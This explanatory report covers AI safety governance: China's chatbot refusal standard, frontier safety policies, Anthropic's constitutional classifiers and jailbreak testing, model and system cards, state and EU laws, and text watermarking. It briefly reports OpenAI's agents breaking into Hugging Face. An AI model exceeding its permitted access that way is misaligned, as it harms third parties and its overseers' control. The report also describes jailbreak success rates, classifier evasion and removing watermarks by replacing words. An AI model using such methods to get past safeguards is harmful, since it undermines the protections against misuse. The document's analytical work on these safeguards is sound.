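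In China, the government decides much of what a chatbot must refuse. The main regulation is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that official standards fill in the details. The government's standards committee published a technical document in February 2024, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. A full national standard based on it took effect on 1 November 2025.

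That standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, pornography, discrimination and copyright infringement. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal or "unhealthy" material, and it must answer all others.

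An appendix describes how to test this. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and updates both sets every month. Testers pick at least 300 from each set. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

A separate test covers the answers the model gives when it doesn't refuse. The provider prepares at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and testers use at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The test uses the model's unfiltered output, so a provider can't pass by adding a good filter to a badly trained model. Providers also need a filter, because they must check what users type and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

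China's limit on unnecessary refusals is unusual. Microsoft and Google leave it to customers to complain about over-refusal or change a setting. In China, the questions a model should answer include ones about the country's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't comply by refusing to discuss politics at all. But the answers mustn't harm the national image, so the safest course for a developer is to train the model to give the official view.

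It is less clear how strictly the authorities enforce these numbers. The 90% requirement is in the main text, but the refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the American research group that published the translation, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies are competing so fiercely. But the standard is meant to support the registration of services that can influence public opinion, so a company that wants to register has a strong reason to meet the figures. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so the figures are unlikely to have surprised them.

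The Chinese state therefore generally compels chatbots to refuse certain requests, even if the exact percentages are closer to an official expectation. Some of these refusals would probably exist anyway, because the Chinese list includes violence, pornography and ethnic hatred, and Microsoft filters much the same things without such a law. But neither Microsoft nor Google has a filter category for subversion or harm to the national image. Chinese developers might avoid those subjects out of caution even without a technical standard, but that caution would still be a response to state pressure.

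## Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse

In the United States, unlike in China, AI developers wrote most of the rules on biological and cyber misuse themselves, in published policies where they promise stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Under these policies, companies have shipped some costly protections without waiting for a disaster, but they can also change the policies.

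### How an if-then policy works

METR introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and the first company published one that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish one.

The developer defines a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. It then tests new models for that ability. Anthropic, for instance, ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add stronger safeguards before releasing it.

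With this design, developers avoid the expense of safeguards that weak models don't need. They also set the rules before there is a finished product that people at the company are eager to sell.

The thresholds are mostly qualitative. Anthropic's applies to a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry applies to a model that gives novices "meaningful" help with known threats. Careful people could disagree about whether a model had reached either threshold.

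### Where Google, Meta and xAI differ

A model increases the risk of misuse only if it adds to what people could do without it, so a risk assessment depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares its own with a world without generative AI. Under these baselines, neither company can excuse a new model by saying that a rival's chatbot would help terrorists just as much. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which seems to leave room for that excuse.

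Of the three policies, Google's covers the widest range of risks, including manipulation and models that pursue their own aims. Meta's covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but Meta promises to stop development if a model poses a critical risk that the company can't reduce.

xAI, which makes Grok, relies more on numerical benchmarks. These should be easier for outsiders to check, but xAI describes them as measures it "may utilize". In December 2025, METR found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all had conditions for holding back a release. Of the five, only xAI had no conditions for halting development. It also had no commitment on how often to test its models.

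### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, May 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, it released every model under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Anthropic applied its stricter safety level to Opus 4 without having established that the model was over the threshold, because its policy also requires that level when the company can't show that a model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need the stricter protections, but had started preparing them anyway because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

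Anthropic intended the new filters to stop the model from guiding someone through a long weapons project, not from giving out a single fact that is easy to find elsewhere. It was most worried about universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. It also set up monitoring to spot jailbreaks and a bounty for people who reported them.

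ASL-3 also included more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model's weights. A thief with the weights could run the model without any filters. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Because the weights are so large, this limit would give the company time to notice someone copying them.

Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust these protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Instead, it has extended its filters to more subjects.

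### OpenAI's High classification, July 2025

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls the decision precautionary.

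OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed practical help with biology that could be used for either medicine or an attack. It also added a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the reply by type of risk and determines whether the user may see it. The monitor covers all of ChatGPT Agent's traffic, including its messages to other software. OpenAI can also ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

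ChatGPT Agent received the new classification even though it scored about the same as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities, according to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis. But OpenAI made a new argument for releasing the model. For the first time, the company was relying on its safeguards to make a model safe, and not only on the model's lack of dangerous abilities.

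*Risky Business*, published by NTI, which works on biosecurity, praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence of risk. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes a more worried view of the same decision, that humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies". Both views are fair, because OpenAI did more than its evidence required and nobody could have forced it to.

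OpenAI has since applied the classification to the reasoning version of GPT-5, again as a precaution. GPT-5.5 Instant later became the first of the company's faster "Instant" models to be classified as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic uses the name "constitutional classifiers" for the main filters in ASL-3. The "constitution" is a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of examples of each kind, and Anthropic trains the classifiers to tell them apart. The list of permitted subjects helps limit over-refusal.

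*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Those figures come from automated tests. The same team also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version measured in the automated tests.

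A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how Anthropic had reduced the computing power its classifiers needed. The original design used one classifier for the question and another for the answer. The newer designs evaluate the question and answer together, which makes it harder to hide a dangerous answer behind innocent-looking words.

The latest design starts with a probe, a simple formula that reads numbers the main model has already calculated while writing its reply. This costs almost nothing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a proper classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

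final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the designs. A serious weakness means that an attack got detailed answers to more than five of the roughly eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
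| One classifier for both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the original added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the latest version would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the 2025 and 2026 tests used somewhat different systems.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the previous year's 0.38%, but the version of the older design that they tested had already reached 0.073%. The security result is encouraging but could partly be luck. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with the three or four expected at the old rate.

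The fall in computing cost matters commercially because a company has much less reason to drop a filter that costs almost nothing to run and that few customers notice.

### Fable, Mythos and the June 2026 suspension

Cybersecurity requests are harder to filter than requests about weapons, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws in software. In April 2026, Anthropic therefore limited access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of companies and organisations that defend important software.

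By June, Anthropic considered its safeguards strong enough for a wider release. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity filters lifted, for those defenders. In the month before, it had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It made Fable's classifiers so broad partly because a successful jailbreak would then usually reach only harmless material.

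Three days later the US government applied export controls to both models. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

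Anthropic considered the finding minor because several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It still worked with the government on a stricter classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes the changes as a response to the government's concerns.

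Anthropic adopted the stricter classifier under something close to compulsion. The order restricted who could use the models and didn't itself require a new filter, but Anthropic had little prospect of selling Fable again without satisfying the officials who issued the order. Anthropic adopted the original classifiers without that pressure, since they were in place before the government stepped in.

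Anthropic later updated Fable's biology filters to flag far fewer harmless requests. It kept the division between the two models when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. By then, organisations could apply for Mythos through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### The release pause of November 2026

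Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Eadicicco (2026) writes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is to let safety measures keep up with development. The pause applies to new models, so people with access to Fable 5.2 keep it.

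Amodei also announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that work on the risks could catch up. Anthropic was also under some pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies.

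It is too early to know what the pause will cost. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors apparently didn't expect a serious loss. A pause of a few weeks soon after a major release is also much less damaging than one that lets a rival take customers.

### How voluntary were these safeguards?

Anthropic's ASL-3 and OpenAI's High classification both count as anticipatory adoption, because each company had publicly promised to act at a certain threshold. Both were nearly unprompted, since the companies wrote the promises themselves and no biological attack or lawsuit came first. Anthropic published its research on the classifiers months before it released a model that needed them, so it can't have put the system together for the launch.

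The expense also suggests that the promises affected what the companies did. An extra 23.7% in computing costs is a lot to spend on a threat most customers will never think about. Both companies also acted when they were only unsure about a model, though they could easily have used that uncertainty as an excuse to wait.

The safeguards may have had some commercial benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Amodei reports that those companies then became more interested in the same practices. This could help explain why OpenAI followed Anthropic within two months, but the two companies' models may simply have reached a worrying level of capability at about the same time.

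Developers' commitments to safeguards have always included exceptions. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must first say so publicly. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. The argument for such clauses is sensible, since one company's restraint protects few people if anyone can get the same help from another company. But they also let the least careful developer weaken everyone else's safeguards.

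Anthropic has loosened its own rules as well. About a week before it launched Opus 4, it changed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from that month, points out that no US law then bound the company to its plan. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Nine months later it delayed its next model anyway. It seems more willing to slow down voluntarily than to be bound to do so.

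The prospect of regulation makes the later decisions harder to call voluntary. California now requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish, though they still choose their own thresholds. In June 2026, Amodei called for governments to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November essay presents Anthropic's latest measures as first steps towards legislation the company would like to see. If Anthropic expects a law and hopes to influence it, it has good reason to show that its preferred version is workable.

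OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents is more clearly reactive. In July 2026, some of those agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the break-in and after outside testers found gaps in the monitoring. California sued OpenAI over the break-in that November.

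## Model cards and system cards

Outsiders usually learn from a system card whether a model has reached one of these capability thresholds. The developer writes the card and decides most of what goes into it. Developers started publishing these documents before anyone required them, and by 2024 the largest had promised governments that they would continue. But in 2025, several of them released important models with a late card, a card with little detail, or no card. California law has required a similar document since 1 January 2026.

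### From two pages to two hundred

A team at Google proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) to expose faults that people relying on a model could not see. One of their examples was commercial face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that it failed to detect her face, and later research showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors with darker-skinned women.

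A single accuracy figure can hide a fault like that. If 5% of the test photos show darker-skinned women, a system that fails on a third of those photos and no others is still more than 98% accurate overall. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to report results separately for each group, and for combinations of traits such as sex and skin type.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a document of one or two pages for every released model, much like the datasheet for an electronic component. Its nine sections cover the model's basic details, intended uses, factors that could affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Under the proposal, developers who couldn't describe their training data in full would give a minimal account of it.

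The model card format suits a model with one job. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments. A chatbot, by contrast, has thousands of uses, and some of the worst harm may come from people who deliberately misuse it. Developers also release chatbots with filters and account settings that a card about the model alone would not cover.

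A system card covers the product as well as the model, and reports tests for dangerous abilities and attempts to break the safeguards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would report on its major models, so it adopted the practice unprompted. OpenAI's card for a newer coding model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes both the model's safety training and a product setting that controls which websites the agent may visit. The two names overlap in practice, and Google still calls its safety documents model cards.

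Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 with a 212-page system card, according to thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day with far fewer words and benchmarks.

### What companies disclose and what they leave out

Length is a poor guide to what a card contains, because a company can write 200 pages on safety tests and nothing on where its training data came from. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, compares what companies disclose in more detail. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on how a company built its main model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on how people use it. The index counts everything a company makes public, including material outside the card.

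For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers scored each indicator independently. They agreed 89% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The table gives the share of indicators that each of four companies met in selected areas. Some areas have only four or five indicators, so a single answer can move a score by 20 points or more.

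| What the company discloses | IBM (Granite 3.3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | OpenAI (o3) | xAI (Grok 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it obtained training data | 100% | 25% | 8% | 0% |
| Computing power and energy used | 100% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Basic facts about the model | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Capabilities | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Risks | 100% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
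| Monitoring after release | 100% | 57% | 71% | 0% |
| Rules for users | 80% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

IBM discloses nearly everything, while xAI discloses little beyond rules for users. Anthropic and OpenAI fall in between. They disclose a fair amount about risks and safeguards, the main subjects of a system card, but very little about the training data and basic design that Mitchell and colleagues wanted in a model card.

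Companies have good reasons to avoid those older fields. A list of training data could help copyright holders sue, and details of computing power could help rivals. Safety results are easier to publish because they support the company's case for releasing the model. Even so, only four of the 13 companies in the index published risk tests at launch, though 12 published tests of what their models could do. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, whereas reports of its risks may invite lawsuits.

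Documentation of safeguards is also hard to check. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had added after the main stage of training, but only three published evidence of how well these worked. None of them released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

### Why the index fell in 2025

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Individual scores in 2025 ranged from 14, for xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney, to 95 for IBM, the highest in the index's history. Much of the fall in the average comes from changes in the index, so it does not by itself show that companies became much more secretive in a year.

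Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, only nine were unchanged, 55 were new, and 36 were revised, often to make them stricter. For instance, a company could earn a point in 2024 for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

The index also covered a different set of companies in 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney were new and scored between 14 and 32. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six points, compared with 17 for the full index.

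Fewer companies also helped with the research. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to prepare a report on their own practices, compared with 30% in 2025. The researchers compiled reports for six companies that didn't prepare their own, and these scored about half as high as the reports companies prepared themselves. Some of that gap reflects information the researchers couldn't find. Secretive companies may also be less willing to prepare a report, in which case the low participation would itself be a sign of declining openness.

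The earlier rise is no more reliable, because the researchers used only information that was already public in 2023, but let companies disclose new information in their reports in 2024. The new information covered almost 17 indicators per company on average.

The strongest evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped disclosing specific information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the size of its training data and the energy it used, then withheld both. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 included the categories of behaviour it restricted, but Meta published neither a report nor those categories for Llama 4. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how staff and software caught people who broke its rules. The card for o3 has far less on this, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI still does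 all of that work.

Some companies disclosed more. IBM gained 31 points, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The four companies in the 2025 index that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer made it. IBM advertises its openness. Documentation may also matter to people who download models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads. Developers seem to provide full documentation by default where customers ask for it, which most chatbot users never do.

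### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing cards of 2025

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised it as the leader on common benchmarks. It published no model card, although it had promised at the White House and at the Seoul summit to report on the capabilities and limits of its models. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that the documentation had still not appeared a week later.

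About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page card, which one expert on AI governance called "meager". A longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They objected to the delay and to the lack of detail about outside testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the model's testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

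The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. Google had called the model a preview, and the letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed from the day the public can use it. That definition seems more sensible, since a preview that anyone can open carries much the same risks as a finished product.

The three-week delay is hard to excuse if Google had finished the tests before launch, as it said, because it then only had to write up the results in six pages. The card counts as anticipatory adoption because Google had promised one, though questions from the press may have sped up its release. The statement about the AI Security Institute looks more reactive. Google didn't answer when reporters asked about government testing in April, but it did after the lawmakers complained.

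Other developers had similar lapses that year:

- OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card.
- Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's.
- OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, released in April. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks.
- xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July without a card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly within days, and xAI published a card in August.

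OpenAI's argument has some merit, because a model weaker than those already on sale probably adds little danger. But the argument also lets the developer decide which of its models need a report.

So many lapses within a few months suggest a common cause. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under growing pressure to be first. Their promises were still in place, but the political pressure to keep them had eased, since the new US administration had cancelled its predecessor's executive order on AI and was telling companies to put growth ahead of safety.

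### What California, New York and the EU require

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it would turn voluntary commitments into law and have developers compete under the same rules. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, in practice those of the largest developers.

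The developer must publish a transparency report by the time such a model launches, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. The largest companies must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators, but may remove trade secrets, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. An existing system card can serve as the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

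The law would have helped with some of the problems of 2025. A company can no longer publish the card for a covered model three weeks after launch. It also can't exempt a model on the grounds that it has a better one, because coverage depends on computing power. But outsiders will struggle to check which models are covered, because only two of the 13 companies in the index, IBM and Writer, disclose how much computing power they used. The law does less about cards that lack detail, because it requires summaries and sets no minimum length.

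Legislators weakened the bill with late amendments. These cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also removed the duty to publish risk assessments for models that a company uses only internally. The state receives summaries of these assessments but keeps them confidential. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

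New York followed on 19 December 2025 with the RAISE Act. The governor signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). Like California's law, it requires published safety policies, transparency reports and reports of serious incidents. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so releases in 2026 can't show whether it works. Illinois has since passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) supports this approach on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for more detailed rules.

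The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026. Companies can comply by following a code of practice. By the end of 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed all of it and xAI had signed part. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among those that hadn't signed, but the rules still apply to any model they offer in the EU.

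Most of the documentation the EU requires doesn't have to be public. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing it. The main exception is a public summary of the training data, which every provider must produce whether or not it signs the code. The summary is a stronger test than California's report of whether compulsion changes what companies disclose, because they have rarely described their training data voluntarily. Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to raise scores in future editions of the index. They also found an early sign of the code's influence: Google had added harmful manipulation, one of the risks the code names, to its safety policy.

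### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first alleged violation

The two launches of 5 February 2026 came five weeks after California's law took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI both published a system card that day, as the law requires, but both had usually done so before. The law requires only a few summaries, and Anthropic's card is 212 pages long, so the company chose to include most of what is in it.

The latest edition on the index's website dates from December 2025, before the law took effect, so it can't show whether companies with weaker records have improved. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat some basic questions as open, including how detailed companies' safety policies should be. They also want California to build its capacity to check what companies report.

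OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity, soon caused a dispute. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI's safety policy called for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them and had therefore broken the law, which requires large developers to follow their own policies.

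OpenAI denied this, calling the wording of its policy "ambiguous" and saying it had clarified the meaning in the system card (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI reads the policy as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

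The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove this, since an earlier, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive test and was relying on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, didn't find the policy ambiguous at all.

OpenAI's reading may be what it originally meant, but it clarified the policy in the same document that announced the release, so it could have chosen the explanation that permitted the release. OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently from the way it had with ChatGPT Agent, which got biology safeguards as a precaution. This time it left out the extra safeguards, even though it had no definitive evidence that the model lacked autonomy.

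The case also exposes a weakness in the law, which lets companies write the policies they must follow and so makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained about "how low the floor SB 53 sets". Still, the group could make its allegation only because OpenAI had published both the policy and the model's classification. California's attorney general can seek penalties, but in February the office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

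## Watermarks and provenance labels

An image has to carry a mark for viewers to tell whether it is AI-generated, because a system card describes only the model. Google and OpenAI began marking images years before European or American law required it. Marking text took longer because text is harder to mark and many users would rather nobody could tell where their text came from.

### Four kinds of mark

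A visible label is a logo in the corner of a picture or a line of text saying that AI made it. People can read it without special software, but they can also crop it out.

Signed metadata is a note stored in the file alongside the picture. Most large companies follow the C2PA standard, named after the industry group that wrote it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The image generator writes a note recording what made the picture, calculates a fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture) and signs both with a secret key. Other software can then check that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint still matches, so a forger can't easily put OpenAI's signature on a real photograph. Removing the note is much easier, because a screenshot creates a new file without it. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van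 Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) reports that social media platforms also often strip metadata from uploads.

A pixel watermark is part of the picture itself. Computers usually store each pixel's colours as numbers from 0 to 255, and the simplest technique changes some of these numbers by one, for example from 200 to 201. Nobody can see the difference, but ordinary compression can destroy the watermark. Stronger methods spread a pattern across the whole image or hide it in the random noise from which many image generators start. Google's SynthID uses two neural networks trained together, one to add the pattern and one to find it.

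Developers have to encode a text watermark in the choice of words, because plain text has no pixels and metadata is lost when someone copies a paragraph out of a chat window.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and picks one partly at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, so a watermark can influence the choice without changing the meaning.

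In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed one of the basic methods for watermarking text, which Adobe's *The AI watermark paradox* explains for a general audience. Before the model picks each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list" in a way that looks random. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often but can still use a red token where nothing else makes sense.

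Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. The test for a watermark is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, g is the number from the green list and γ is the share that would be green by chance. The top line is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce. The bottom line is the standard deviation, the usual size of a chance variation.

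If half the vocabulary is on each green list, an unmarked 200-token passage should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 140, z is 40 / 7.1, or about 5.7. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 130 million passages.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts because chance variations even out. Replacing a word weakens the evidence from both that word and the next. The replacement is green only by chance, and the detector can no longer recreate the list that the model used for the next word. The table shows the average effect if each list depends only on the token before it.

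| What happens to the passage | Tokens left | Green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 140 | 5.7 |
| Someone copies only 50 tokens | 50 | 35 | 2.8 |
| Someone replaces a quarter of the tokens | 200 | about 122 | 3.2 |
| Someone replaces half of the tokens | 200 | 110 | 1.4 |

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages has a z threshold of about 2.3, so it would usually miss the last passage. If each list depended on the previous four tokens, replacing a quarter of the words would be enough to lower z to about 1.3.

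A commercial system has shown the same weaknesses. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's tests of textGrain, a watermark it announced in October 2026. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the writer has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

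If a university used a detector with a false positive rate of only 1% to check 10,000 honest essays for cheating, it would accuse about 100 innocent students. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* calls that rate too high for many uses, including education.

With SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, the model draws several candidate tokens using its normal probabilities. Each candidate gets random scores computed from the key and the preceding words. The candidates then compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the winner becomes the next token. The detector recalculates the scores and checks whether the chosen words scored higher than expected by chance. Unlike a fixed boost to green tokens, this method can preserve the model's original probabilities on average.

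Google tested whether watermarking makes writing worse by watermarking some of its Gemini chatbot's replies and comparing users' ratings. Anthropic reports that the ratings did not differ significantly, so fear of worse writing is a weak reason to leave text unmarked, except in very short passages.

Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, points out that if a watermark survives editing, somebody could insert malicious sentences into the marked text and make the developer seem to have produced them. Signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to remove. Puccetti found no single method that met all of the EU's requirements for marking text.

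### What Google and OpenAI marked first

Google introduced SynthID for images in August 2023, a month after it and other companies promised the White House to develop marks for AI-generated sound and pictures, so the release counts as anticipatory adoption. Google has also watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). The text watermark was closer to unprompted because the White House pledge didn't cover text, although the EU was adopting its own marking rules that year.

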